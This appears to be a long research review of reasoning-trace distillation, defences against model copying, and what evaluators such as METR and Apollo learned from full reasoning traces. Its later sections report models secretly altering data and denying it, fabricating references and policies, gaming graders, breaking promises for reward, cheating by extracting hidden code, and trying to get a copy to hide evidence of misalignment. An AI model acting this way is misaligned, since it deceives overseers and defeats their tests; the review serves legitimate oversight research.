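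This kind of RL also needs problems with checkable answers. In legal writing or medical advice, a copier would have no simple program to reward the student's occasional successes, so the quality of the trace might matter more. Javaheri and colleagues expect the method to work for long coding tasks, where programs can run tests, but didn't try it.

### One rebuilder for many teachers

In November, *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used only questions and final responses, without summaries. Shen, Fu and colleagues also wanted a single model that could rebuild traces for any teacher. They gave the same questions to four model families with readable traces, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model to prefer the real trace behind each response over an invented one that led to the same response.

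They tested the rebuilt traces by training a student model with 1.5 billion parameters on them. When the teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, the student scored 8.9 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 6.4 points higher on MATH500 than a student trained only on Luna's responses. With four open teachers, training on the rebuilt traces gave better results than training on the real ones in 10 of 12 comparisons on mathematics and science. The rebuilder's training data included nothing from the model family of one of those teachers, MiMo.

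Invented reasoning is unlikely to be better than the original, and the scores suggest other reasons why the student did better with it. The student's best results were 57.9% on GSM8K and 33.2% on MATH500, while Javaheri and colleagues got 72.3% and 54.2% by distilling the same base model. Before training, the student scored 0.2% on a multiple-choice science test where guessing should give about 25%, which suggests that its answers weren't in a form the test could read. Part of the gain may therefore come from learning to answer in the right form, and the real traces may have suited such a small student badly. Each score also comes from a single run. The comparison with answer-only training is more informative than the apparent advantage over real traces.

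In three of the four comparisons, students trained on real traces gave safe responses to harmful requests more often than those trained on rebuilt traces, although none did so more than 22% of the time.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether a final response reveals anything about how the model that wrote it reasons. They rebuilt traces for the same problem from different models' responses, keeping only cases where the final answers agreed. A judge model then compared two rebuilt traces at a time with one model's real trace. It chose the trace rebuilt from that model's own response 57% to 65% of the time, where chance would be 50%. A second judge found a smaller effect in the same direction. A model's answers therefore reveal some of its reasoning habits, but the signal may consist largely of notation and phrasing, and it is much too weak to show what the developer rewarded.

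### Antidistillation sampling

If hiding the trace doesn't stop copying, a provider might instead show a trace that makes poor training data. *Antidistillation Sampling* (Savani, Trockman and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to do this as the teacher model generates the trace.

The provider doesn't know which student a copier will train, so it uses a small model of its own, the proxy, as a stand-in. Before the teacher writes anything, the provider measures the proxy's loss $\ell$ on a set of reasoning problems. It then calculates the gradient $g = \nabla \ell(\theta_P)$ just once, which gives the direction of change in the proxy's weights $\theta_P$ that would raise the loss fastest.

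At each step of the trace, the provider then estimates how much harm every possible next token would do to a student. It compares the probabilities from the proxy with those from a copy whose weights it has moved a tiny distance $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction:

$$\widehat{\Delta}(\cdot \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{\log p(\cdot \mid x_{1:t}; \theta_P + \epsilon g) - \log p(\cdot \mid x_{1:t}; \theta_P)}{\epsilon}$$

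Here $x_{1:t}$ is the text so far. A token that the worsened copy finds more likely gets a positive value, because training on that token would push a student towards being worse. The provider adds this value to the teacher's own preferences and draws the next token from the result:

$$x_{t+1} \sim \frac{1}{Z} \exp\left(\frac{1}{\tau} \log p(\cdot \mid x_{1:t}; \theta_T) + \lambda \widehat{\Delta}(\cdot \mid x_{1:t})\right)$$

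The teacher's weights are $\theta_T$, the temperature $\tau$ controls how random its choices are, $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the defence. Suppose that at $\tau = 1$ the teacher gives one token a probability of 0.6 and another 0.4, and that $\lambda\widehat{\Delta}$ is −0.5 for the first and +0.5 for the second. The defence changes the probabilities to about 0.36 and 0.64, so the teacher will usually write the token that was originally less likely. Each token requires two extra passes through the proxy (*What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, 2026).

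Savani and colleagues used one of DeepSeek's distilled models as the teacher, a Qwen model as the proxy and a Llama model as the student. Training on the teacher's traces made the student perform worse than it did without distillation, while the teacher kept 70% accuracy. Making the teacher's choices more random did the same damage only when its accuracy fell to 20%. The defence worked even though the student and the proxy came from different model families, which matters because a provider can't choose the copier's model.

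### Does the damage survive RL?

Javaheri and colleagues repeated the experiment and added RL. They set the defence at three strengths, which cut the teacher's accuracy by 10%, 30% and 86% of its original value. They consider even the 10% cut too large for a company to accept. The table gives the students' average scores on mathematics. (Llama's untrained score differs from the one in the earlier table, probably because the test used a different prompt.)

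| Traces used for distillation | Qwen 0.5B, before RL | Qwen 0.5B, after RL | Llama 3B, before RL | Llama 3B, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.3 | 40.3 | 12.1 | 24.3 |
| Ordinary | 38.0 | 40.6 | 18.5 | 27.9 |
| Teacher's accuracy cut by 10% | 34.9 | 40.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Cut by 30% | 30.7 | 41.3 | 14.0 | 21.4 |
| Cut by 86% | 13.1 | 34.3 | – | – |

The defence clearly hurt the Qwen student before RL, but after RL the damage had vanished at the two lower strengths. It persisted at the highest strength, but there the teacher was writing very bad traces. Javaheri and colleagues conclude that a defence can look effective only because its designers stopped testing too early.

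The warning is sound, but the Qwen results are weak evidence for it. After RL, the student trained on ordinary traces was only 0.3 points ahead of one trained without any traces. Distillation had therefore given almost no lasting advantage for the defence to remove.

Llama is the better test because ordinary traces did help it, by 3.6 points after RL. The damage lasted, and at both strengths Llama ended up below the student that had skipped distillation. The researchers acknowledge that the defence can sometimes work, but suggest that the student may have done worse simply because its teacher was worse. The provider would be protected either way, but its customers would be using the same worse teacher. Weaker settings, which harmed the teacher less, had no noticeable effect on Llama even before RL.

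### Removing the sentences that matter most

Antidistillation sampling can also produce traces that look broken. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) quotes one containing the words "fiber fiber Aldo drinks fiber". By the paper's count, about 59% of the text in such traces was degenerate, with about 600 repeated tokens in each. Someone copying the model could filter these traces out automatically. The method also lowered the teacher's accuracy, by amounts that varied greatly with the task. At the mildest setting tested, accuracy fell from 54.7% to 53.8% on competition mathematics and from 88.9% to 38.6% on school word problems.

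Their own method deletes sentences from the trace after the teacher has finished writing, so the teacher's answer can't change. It looks for sentences that strongly influence the rest of the trace, identifying them by how much the model attends to them when processing later sentences. It removes expressions of doubt first, then plans and self-checks, and keeps the problem statement and the final answer.

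Students generally learned less as the number of deleted sentences rose from 5 to 30, and the researchers report that random deletion doesn't account for the effect. The deletions left the teacher's measured accuracy unchanged but made the traces harder to follow. A judge model rated the original traces on competition mathematics at 4.62, apparently out of 5. The rating fell to 4.34 after 5 deletions and 2.56 after 30. On school word problems, whose traces are shorter, it fell from 4.89 to 1.06 after 30 deletions.

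Hartman and colleagues didn't report testing the method after RL, so it might fail there too. Deleting plans, doubts and self-checks would also remove much of the evidence outsiders have used to guess at training methods. Such passages made readers of o1's traces suspect a search algorithm. A researcher who didn't know about the deletions could conclude that the developer had trained the model to reason without checking its work.

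Other methods rewrite the trace. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) reports that students trained on its rewritten traces scored about 10% on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test where random guessing would score close to that. A simpler version that swapped 30 tokens in each trace had little effect. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) warns that measuring only the teacher's accuracy misses the harm to users who want to read the reasoning.

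All these defences are for providers that show their traces. Zhang and colleagues point out that someone who rebuilds traces from answers can ignore the displayed reasoning, so a provider could spoil its traces for honest readers without stopping the copying.

### Anthropic's tests on its own traffic

ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's report, describes Anthropic's tests of its defences with real traffic. In Section 5.1.1, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if the copier collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the resulting model gets substantially better at high-risk agent tasks in coding, cyberattacks or biology.

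Anthropic summarises the reasoning trace and also rewrites "connector text", the comments a model makes between tool uses. These comments can reveal much of the model's reasoning even when the trace is hidden. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, replaces passages of 50 to 500 tokens with shorter paraphrases. At the time of the report, the rewriting seems to have covered only Claude Fable 5, and a bug weakened it on one service for a few days after that model launched.

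To measure the effect of its defences, Anthropic fine-tuned base models on transcripts from its own service. The defences clearly reduced how much the models improved at coding and cyberattacks, but the results for biology were mixed. The company described the defences as "not yet highly robust" against people who try to get around them.

This evidence is useful because it covers the long agent tasks that the academic studies leave out. It suggests that summaries make a copier's data worse. But Javaheri and colleagues list it among the tests that stop after distillation, so it doesn't show whether the gap would remain after RL. The threshold of 10,000 transcripts may also be too high for some purposes, since s1 needed only 1,000 traces.

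Anthropic also used a safeguard that silently degraded Fable 5's responses to suspected distillation, and apologised for it in June, according to the news site goargulaainews.web.app (2026). Researchers had objected that this could corrupt evaluations. Anthropic said such requests would now go visibly to Claude Opus 4.8 instead. In September, US agencies nevertheless advised companies to alter responses to suspected distillers, which would again risk corrupting evaluations.

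### Useful to a customer, useful to a student

Javaheri and colleagues think no general defence applied to one response at a time can stop distillation. If the visible text carries the same meaning as the trace, another model can rebuild a trace close enough to the original to train on. A provider can prevent this only by leaving information out, and honest customers lose that information too. A mathematician who asks for a proof and a copier who wants to train a model on proofs may send the same request. Removing steps from the proof harms both, and the mathematician can switch to a competitor.

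The argument is strongest when the customer is paying for the working itself, as with a proof, a program or an explanation, and weaker when the customer wants only a result. Someone who asks how many pens a shop can't sell may be happy with "17", and a student model learns very little from that. Zhang and colleagues' results also suggest that providers can withhold some material. Without summaries, their copier did no better than it would have by using R1's free traces. Many customers could do without summaries, though developers who use them to find errors would object.

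Hiding the trace can still be useful. Rebuilding it takes extra work, and summaries can keep passwords and other private material out of view, as Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge. They favour two further approaches.

One defense against copying is to refuse requests in particular subjects. Few customers need help with cyberattacks, so a company can block most such requests without ruining its product. Fable 5's safeguards blocked Zhipu, but Zhipu moved on to other models, so refusals on one model may only shift the copying to others. This approach also won't protect mathematics or ordinary programming, because many customers pay for help with those subjects.

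The other approach is to look for patterns across many requests. Someone copying a model wants thousands of proofs, for example, where a mathematician might want ten. This approach could also catch people who use a model to grade answers or write training problems, which they can do even when the trace is hidden. Javaheri and colleagues believe that companies mostly detect copying campaigns after the fact. That may be too pessimistic, since Google says it recognised one in real time and Anthropic found MiniMax's while it was still running.

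Copiers can make detection harder by spreading their requests across many accounts. If Zhang and colleagues' 10,000 requests were divided among 1,000 accounts, each would send only ten, no more than an ordinary customer might send in an afternoon. The provider would have to link the accounts through payments, timing or similar questions, and it can compare questions only if it keeps them. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic is moving towards storing data from its most capable models for 30 days, mainly to detect cyberattacks and weapons work that no single request would reveal. The same records could help it find copiers, but customers who now have agreements that Anthropic will keep none of their data would have to give up those agreements.

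## What outside evaluators have seen in full reasoning traces

Companies that hide reasoning traces from their customers have shown some traces to outside evaluators. METR, a research nonprofit, tests how much AI systems can do without human help, and Apollo Research looks for models that deceive their developers or users. Both have tested OpenAI's models since o1, and the published accounts of that work are the best public evidence of what outsiders can learn from raw traces.

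### Testing o1 without its reasoning

Apollo first tested o1 without seeing its reasoning traces. OpenAI (2024) described the tests in o1's system card, the safety report released with the model. Apollo gave o1 a goal, let it discover that its developers or users wanted something else, and watched what it did. In 19% of runs of one data-processing task, o1 appeared to follow instructions but secretly altered the data to suit the goal Apollo had given it.

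Apollo needed to know how o1 had reasoned to tell whether its actions were planned or mistaken, so it prompted the model for short summaries of its reasoning. But when Apollo confronted o1 about its actions, the model denied them or made up an explanation 99% of the time. If such a model admits to a plan in a summary, that is useful evidence, but the lack of an admission does very little to show that it had no plan.

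OpenAI, which could read the traces, had GPT-4o check about 100,000 of o1-preview's traces and answers for deception, and GPT-4o flagged 180 of them. In 43 cases, the trace showed signs that the model was knowingly making something up, often a reference to an article or a book. Someone who saw only the answer couldn't tell whether a false reference was given knowingly or by mistake.

METR tested an early checkpoint of o1 (a copy saved during development) on long tasks, and judged that about 70% of the failures probably didn't reflect the model's real ability. In many of them, o1 had failed to use its tools correctly, and METR didn't know which tool formats OpenAI had trained the model on. So an evaluator may need to know a small part of the training method just to measure a model properly.

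### Access since GPT-5

Both organisations read reasoning traces from GPT-5, as OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes. METR later read traces from the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It also had raw traces from GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026).

| Model | Evaluator | Access to traces | Volume | Terms of publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, December 2024 | Apollo | None, only summaries written by o1 | – | Not stated |
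| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | In some tests | 789 runs | OpenAI reviewed the report |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Apollo | Yes, with a rate limit | Over 4,600 samples | Not stated |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | In some tests | 81 transcripts | Confidentiality agreement, OpenAI's approval |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | Yes, through the API | Not stated | Confidentiality agreement, OpenAI's approval |

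OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's reports on the last two models. METR says both sides understood this as a check for confidential material, and that the review didn't change its conclusions. METR also says that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public shouldn't treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

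The review affects which traces the public sees. Sato, a METR staff member, listed what METR had removed from its GPT-5 report, including "some longer reasoning trace extracts" and details of OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions. Sato added that the cuts did not affect the conclusions.

Access to traces can also expose an evaluator's work to the developer. The service through which METR read GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's traces did not offer zero data retention, so OpenAI could keep the requests, including METR's test tasks. METR also had a tight schedule. It first got traces on 5 November 2025, learned on 12 November that a bug might have affected the final checkpoint, and sent OpenAI a draft report two days later.

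Evaluators have since gained wider access to models. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), METR tested the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for a report on the risks of AI development.

### What the traces added

Evaluators want traces partly because a wrong answer looks the same whether the model failed or pretended to. Deliberately doing worse on a test than one could is called sandbagging. METR had o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, search the 789 GPT-5 runs for signs of sandbagging, and it found no clear evidence. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), automated review of the reasoning helped show that GPT-5 probably wasn't sandbagging, and it detected many cases of cheating.

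There was less evidence about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR used a GPT-5 monitor on 51 of the transcripts, and people read the other 30. The monitor flagged seven runs for sandbagging, but all seven were false alarms. In an earlier test, the monitor had caught 79% of artificial examples. At that rate, if the model had written about sandbagging in 2% of its runs, METR would still have had a 44% chance of catching none in those 51 transcripts. METR called its sample very limited and drew no confident conclusions from the traces.

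Traces can also show whether a model knows it is being tested, and METR's staff found GPT-5 reasoning about this when they read its traces. In one run it recognised its task as almost word for word "the well-known Metr 'Fix Embedding' challenge", though in others it named the wrong test or organisation. Recognising a task suggests that the model saw something about it in training, perhaps only a public description. An evaluator would then have to check whether the model worked out the solution or recalled it.

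Apollo's results show that reasoning traces can change how we interpret a score. GPT-5 took deceptive actions in about 4% of runs, compared with 8% for o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. When GPT-5 acted covertly, Apollo found deceptive reasoning beforehand, so these actions weren't accidents. But GPT-5 also often reasoned about what "the grader" wanted, and it was less likely to show awareness of being tested in the runs where it acted covertly. Some of its good behaviour may therefore have been an attempt to pass the test, a possibility Apollo could not have seen from the answers alone.

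Evaluators can often see cheating without traces, because the model has to act in order to cheat. METR found 14 cheating runs among 385 with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, although it had visible reasoning for only a small share of its main tests. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard set-up. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure, or over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR doesn't say how many of these cheats it found by reading traces.

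OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) concludes that monitoring a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. In April 2026, OpenAI added results from tests in 24 environments to GPT-5's system card. Monitors that could read the trace were again much better at spotting problems than those that saw only actions. Outside evaluators would presumably also spot more problems if they could read the traces.

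### Written rules in the trace

The clearest sign of training in the published traces is discussion of policy. OpenAI first explained how its rules had got into o1's reasoning three months after announcing the model, in *Deliberative alignment* (2024).

Deliberative alignment trains a model to reason over written policies before it answers. OpenAI starts with a reasoning model that has had no safety training. For each safety-related request, it adds the text of the relevant policy to the model's instructions and has the model write a trace and an answer. A reward model, which can also read the policy, scores the results, and OpenAI keeps those that score well. It then removes the policy from the instructions and fine-tunes the model on the request, trace and answer. The model must produce reasoning that refers to a policy it can't see, so it has to learn what the policy contains. Finally,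 OpenAI applies RL, with the same reward model providing part of the reward.

In a published example, a user asks in a simple cipher how to pay for a pornographic website without the police tracing the payment. In the trace, o1 decodes the message, writes "Let's check the policy", classes the request as facilitating "illicit behavior", and decides to refuse. o1's first published traces had suggested that it consults written rules, and OpenAI's account of the method confirms this. From the trace alone, a reader couldn't rule out that OpenAI had supplied the policy in hidden instructions alongside the request.

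The exact wording of a rule is much less reliable. Of the 180 responses that GPT-4o flagged, 91 involved policies that o1 had made up. In one case, a user wanted help with a study plan for a Chinese university. The trace includes a question about whether such plans are "the final result of some evaluation", with that phrase in quotation marks as if quoted from a rule. o1 then classifies writing one as "doping" and refuses. OpenAI says the model hallucinated this policy.

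Anyone reconstructing OpenAI's rules from o1's traces would therefore include some that don't exist. Collecting many traces on one subject would help, since a real rule should recur in similar words, but a model can also reproduce a rule with the same error every time.

### Talk of graders and rewards

Apollo saw more of OpenAI's training in joint research than in its tests of finished models, because the joint researchers could compare checkpoints from different points in o3's RL training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes what they found in the traces. "Metagaming" is the post's term for reasoning about how a task is scored or monitored, beyond what the task describes.

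An earlier study by Apollo and OpenAI of training against scheming found that the released o3 sometimes remarked that a task looked like an alignment test, and that this affected how often it misbehaved. The new work investigated the source of these remarks and found that they rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples in alignment tests during a stretch of RL that was aimed only at capabilities and included no alignment tasks.

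In one published excerpt, o3 reasons about whether "hidden tests" will catch the shortcut it took on a coding task. In another, it tries to choose the answer that will "maximize final reward". A reader could infer that OpenAI trained o3 by RL with automated graders, and that some coding tasks had tests the model couldn't see.

That inference is fairly strong for the researchers, who had access to the checkpoints. They could watch the habit grow during RL, and in one environment it grew while the traces stayed about the same length, so the model wasn't just writing more about everything. Someone with only the released o3 would have a weaker case, because the web is full of text about graders, benchmarks and RL, and a model could have picked up the subject there. In one of the tests, the instructions also told the model it was in an evaluation.

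These excerpts contain no details of the actual graders. One o3 trace includes guesses that a language model might judge how believable the response is, or that the scoring might use an embedding (a list of numbers that represents a text) or look for certain keywords. Because these are only guesses, the trace can't reveal how the grader works.

The amount of metagaming in a released model's reasoning also doesn't show how much RL the model went through. Between the late RL checkpoint and the released o3, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples in a test about falsifying logs, but rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in a test of sandbagging. It is rare in ordinary use, where OpenAI confirmed it in about 0.03% of the ChatGPT responses it sampled. A copier could collect thousands of ordinary traces and find hardly any examples, while evaluators see many because they design tests that provoke it.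 By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had a heading for metagaming.

### Testing whether the talk matters

Whether a model mentions a grader in its reasoning doesn't establish whether thoughts about the grader affect its actions. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested for this effect in o3's checkpoints. They fine-tuned two copies of the same checkpoint on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

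| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. RL apparently made the model much more responsive to what it believed a grader wanted. The checkpoints had no safety training, and the trend was stronger in some tests than in others, so the result doesn't describe the o3 that customers used. It is still better evidence of a training effect than any remark in a trace, because the researchers changed the model's belief and measured what happened.

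Someone reading the traces would have missed some of the effect. In tests targeting this behaviour, the two checkpoints mentioned graders in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so in at least 7% of transcripts they took such actions without mentioning a grader.

The experiment required fine-tuning the model, which evaluators who only receive traces can't do. Anyone can try it on a model with public weights, as the researchers did with gpt-oss-120b. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points for the original model and 86 for versions that other people had trained to cheat on tests. But the method measures how a model responds to graders that the researchers made up, so even it doesn't identify what a developer originally rewarded.

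### Odd words

Late in o3's RL training, the model increasingly used "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be monitoring or scoring it. OpenAI found these terms only after extensive manual reading. A word's meaning could also change during training, so a search for a fixed list of words would have missed much of the reasoning about oversight.

The model also used "Redwood" for almost anything to do with AI safety or testing, and in five of the tests it wrote that name more often than "OpenAI". Redwood Research is an AI safety group. OpenAI may have trained o3 on Redwood's tests, but it is at least as likely that o3 learned the name from pretraining text about the group and came to use it as a general label.

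Another recurring word is "illusions". OpenAI lists it among the terms that appear when o3's reasoning degenerates, and METR published a trace in which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max mentions "code illusions". OpenAI may not have strongly rewarded tidy prose in its models' traces, which is plausible because DeepSeek's R1-Zero also wrote strangely when its rewards ignored readability.

The newer model may have learned this language from the older one's traces, or similar RL may have produced it in both models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mentions that OpenAI sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of earlier ones. METR saw limited evidence that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max used less of this language than GPT-5, which could reflect a change in training or the small sample.

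Words like "watchers" might help more with tracing copies, as in the comparison of Kimi K3 with Claude, than with reconstructing a training method.

### Whether anyone scored the trace

Evaluators particularly want to know whether a developer trained the trace to look good, because that determines how far they can trust it. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly. OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR argued that a developer who can catch such incidents would probably also catch worse ones, and it gave OpenAI credit for not training against the chain of thought. METR would worry more about a future model with far fewer visible faults, because that model might have learned to hide them.

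An openly incriminating trace is good evidence that the developer didn't heavily and successfully penalise such reasoning. The developer may still have applied lighter pressure, as OpenAI did by accident with earlier models. In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that some of the models grading its RL runs had been able to read the traces. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled 1.5% of attempts. Anthropic had made a similar mistake in 8% of RL episodes for three of its models.

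OpenAI found the mistake by building software to scan its past training runs, not by noticing anything odd in the traces. It then compared the scores graders gave with and without access to the reasoning and found no clear difference. A measure of how well monitors can detect problems from the trace also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI concluded that the mistake probably had no substantial effect.

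Redwood Research mostly agreed, saying that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. It was still concerned about rare statements. If the model wrote about wanting power in 0.1% of the affected attempts, and the grader marked down only those, that would be 15 in every million attempts. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error.) The model could learn to stop writing such things while its other reasoning stayed the same, and OpenAI's measure would barely change. Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed this kind of reasoning at perhaps 3%.

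Whether so few attempts could matter depends on the size of the RL run, which OpenAI withheld as commercially sensitive. OpenAI pointed to experiments in which training on traces hadn't changed the traces much. Nearly all of these experiments had more affected samples than the released models did. Redwood found this convincing for the properties OpenAI had tested, but warned that other properties might change faster.

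OpenAI has trouble answering this question even with access to every trace. o3's metagaming almost vanished from the log test, and misbehaviour there fell too, from 95.2% to 0.7%. Later training could have given the model better reasons for behaving well, or the model could have stopped writing down its old reasons. In March 2026, OpenAI was still working on a way to tell the difference.

Evaluators have therefore relied on what companies tell them. OpenAI assured METR that it had put no direct training pressure on GPT-5 or GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to hide misaligned reasoning. METR said it had not independently verified the assurances for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Because a company can train on traces without realising it, an evaluator checking such assurances would need records of what each grader saw during RL.

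### What the excerpts leave out

None of these published excerpts contains the reward code, data mix, settings or amount of computing power used in a training run. A trace can include only what the model has learned or what is in its context, and developers have no reason to give the model most of this information. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, an o3 checkpoint found a file called "grader.py" and added irrelevant code to satisfy it. But this was a test of reward-seeking, so the file reveals nothing about the graders OpenAI used to train o3. A real grader could appear in a trace if a developer left it where the model could read it during training, but an evaluator would need traces from that training run to find it.

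OpenAI's published writing is more specific about rewards than the traces are. The GPT-5 system card explains that the company made some tasks impossible, for instance by disabling the model's tools or removing an image, and rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete them. In tests with broken browsing tools, the deception rate was 11% for GPT-5 and 61% for o3. An evaluator who read a trace in which GPT-5 decided to admit that an image was missing would see the honesty, but it could have come from this reward, example traces or a written rule.

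METR also asked OpenAI for information to check its forecast of how capable OpenAI's models might become over the following six months. OpenAI provided information that supported the forecast's assumptions, but METR's public report describes that information only as confidential.

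## What an evaluator could carry away, and how access terms limit it

An evaluator who reads full traces has the kind of text that copiers try to extract. Its value to a copier depends on how much there is, what subjects it covers, and how much leaves the developer's control.

### A worked estimate

Suppose, using invented figures, that an evaluator runs a model 10 times on each of 2,000 tasks and the traces average 12,000 tokens. The evaluator then has 20,000 traces containing 240 million tokens. A test of 200 tasks, also run 10 times each, yields 2,000 traces and 24 million tokens. If the developer withholds the traces and the answers average 500 tokens, the 2,000-task test yields 10 million tokens of answers.

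| Collection | Texts | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| s1's training set | 1,000 traces | 4.7 million |
| Large test, answers only | 20,000 answers | 10 million |
| Small test | 2,000 traces | 24 million |
| Large test | 20,000 traces | 240 million |
| DeepSeek's fine-tuning data for R1 | 804,745 examples | 4.3 billion |
| Alibaba's exchanges with Claude, May to July 2026 | over 151 million | not published |

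The large test produces about 50 times as much text as s1 used. Its 20,000 traces are more than the 17,000 from R1 that greatly improved Li and colleagues' student model, and twice the number of transcripts at which Anthropic starts to count a distillation attack as successful. But DeepSeek used 40 times as many examples, and Alibaba sent Claude 20,000 requests every 18 minutes on average. The published evaluations were smaller than the large test. METR searched 789 GPT-5 runs for sandbagging, and Apollo collected just over 4,600 samples.

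Not all of the 20,000 traces would be useful for training. Student models learned almost as well from traces with wrong answers as from those with correct ones, so failed attempts reduce the useful total only slightly. Traces cut off by a length limit before reaching an answer are worse for training, as s1's truncated examples showed. If 10% of the attempts end that way, 18,000 traces remain.

Guha and colleagues found that sixteen answers to one question trained a student model about as well as answers to sixteen different questions. At that ratio, their datasets of 31,600 examples would contain about 2,000 questions, the same number as the large test. The small test has only 200, well below the range they tried.

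The largest deduction is for traces on subjects a rival doesn't want. Safety evaluators spend many of their tasks on deception, sabotage and requests the model should refuse, and a rival gains little from traces of refusals. If 40% of the tasks cover something a rival wants, such as programming, the large test shrinks to 7,200 traces from 800 tasks and the small one to 720 traces from 80 tasks. The 7,200 could still noticeably improve a strong student in those subjects. The 720 might help a little, but they cover only 80 tasks, while s1's 1,000 traces came from 1,000 different questions, selected from 59,000. One advantage of the evaluator's traces is that its tasks tend to be hard and to need long solutions, which were also criteria for selecting s1's questions.

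Without traces, the 10 million tokens of answers are poor training text. The early ChatGPT copies were trained on up to 15 times as many tokens and gained little except style. Summaries would make the answers more useful, since Zhang and colleagues rebuilt helpful traces from only 10,000 answers and summaries. *The Distillation Game* (2026) points out that tool-use sequences, corrections and feedback on proposed solutions can also become training data. An evaluator who tests an agent records much of this even if the developer hides every trace.

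### What the evaluator would still need

Someone who wanted to copy the model would need a good base model to train. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, trained 24 kinds of student on sets of 1,900 mathematics traces, about the size of the small test. Afterwards, the students' scores on school word problems ranged from about 1% for a model with 135 million parameters to about 92% for one with 4 billion. The best students could almost certainly solve most of these problems before this training, so the range reflects the base models more than the traces.

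Anyone can download a strong open model, so this is a small obstacle. Fine-tuning is also cheap. s1's largest run used slightly less text than the large test would yield and took 394 chip-hours, or about $800 at $2 an hour.

RL costs far more, with DeepSeek estimating R1-Zero's computing cost at $202,000. It also needs tasks that a program can score. Evaluators have an unusual advantage because their tests often consist of such tasks. But 2,000 tasks is well short of the tens of thousands that Anthropic says copiers want, and evaluators could no longer use those tasks to fairly test a model trained on them.

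A nonprofit or government institute has little reason to build a copy of the model it evaluates. The more realistic danger is that someone breaks into its servers or an employee takes the logs to a rival developer. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) wrote in October 2026 that it had recently changed the security of its evaluations and that some of the work was unfinished.

### What each level of access yields

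The table assumes an evaluator who keeps everything it receives.

| Access | What it could imitate | Training material gained | What it could infer about the method | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Style, and some narrow skills | Grades, new tasks, records of tool use | What the model refuses, and which formats it prefers | How the model reached its answers |
| Answers and summaries | Some reasoning on problems with checkable answers, after rebuilding traces | Outlines of solutions | Little more, because another model writes the summaries | The wording of the traces |
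| A few hundred full traces | A way of working that a strong base model can nearly manage already | A small set of starting examples | Signs of written rules, graders and hidden tests | How often rare behaviour occurs |
| 20,000 full traces | Much of the reasoning in the subjects tested | A fine-tuning dataset | The same signs, with better estimates of how common they are | Training problems, reward code, data mix, order of stages |
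| Weights | Everything the model can do | Unlimited traces, with token probabilities | How the model responds to experiments on its beliefs about graders | The same records, unless the developer publishes them |

An evaluator's ability to imitate the model grows steadily down the table. Most clues about the training method appear in the first few hundred traces, and having 20,000 mainly makes the inferences more precise. A developer worried about copying should therefore limit how much text an evaluator can take away, but to protect its training method it has to be careful about who reads even a few traces.

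The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that UK AISI's researchers don't receive information about how companies train the top models, although the institute tests many of them.

### Reading rooms, caps and summaries

A developer can prevent all copying by refusing access. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, Anthropic did not let UK AISI test that model before its September 2026 release, though it gave access to similar American organisations. ITPro mentions fears of protectionism rather than of copying. Without access, the institute could not look for problems before launch.

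A milder restriction is to let evaluators read traces only on the developer's premises and leave with their notes. They could not take away enough text to train a model, but they could easily remember that the model kept mentioning hidden tests. The restriction therefore does much more to prevent copying of the model's abilities than to keep its training method secret.

It also makes the test harder to run. A trace of 12,000 tokens is about 9,000 words, or nearly 40 minutes of reading, so one person would need about six working years to read all 20,000. The evaluators would have to search the traces with software, and if they did this on the developer's machines, the developer could see their searches. Those would reveal which behaviour the evaluators suspected and might expose their test tasks.

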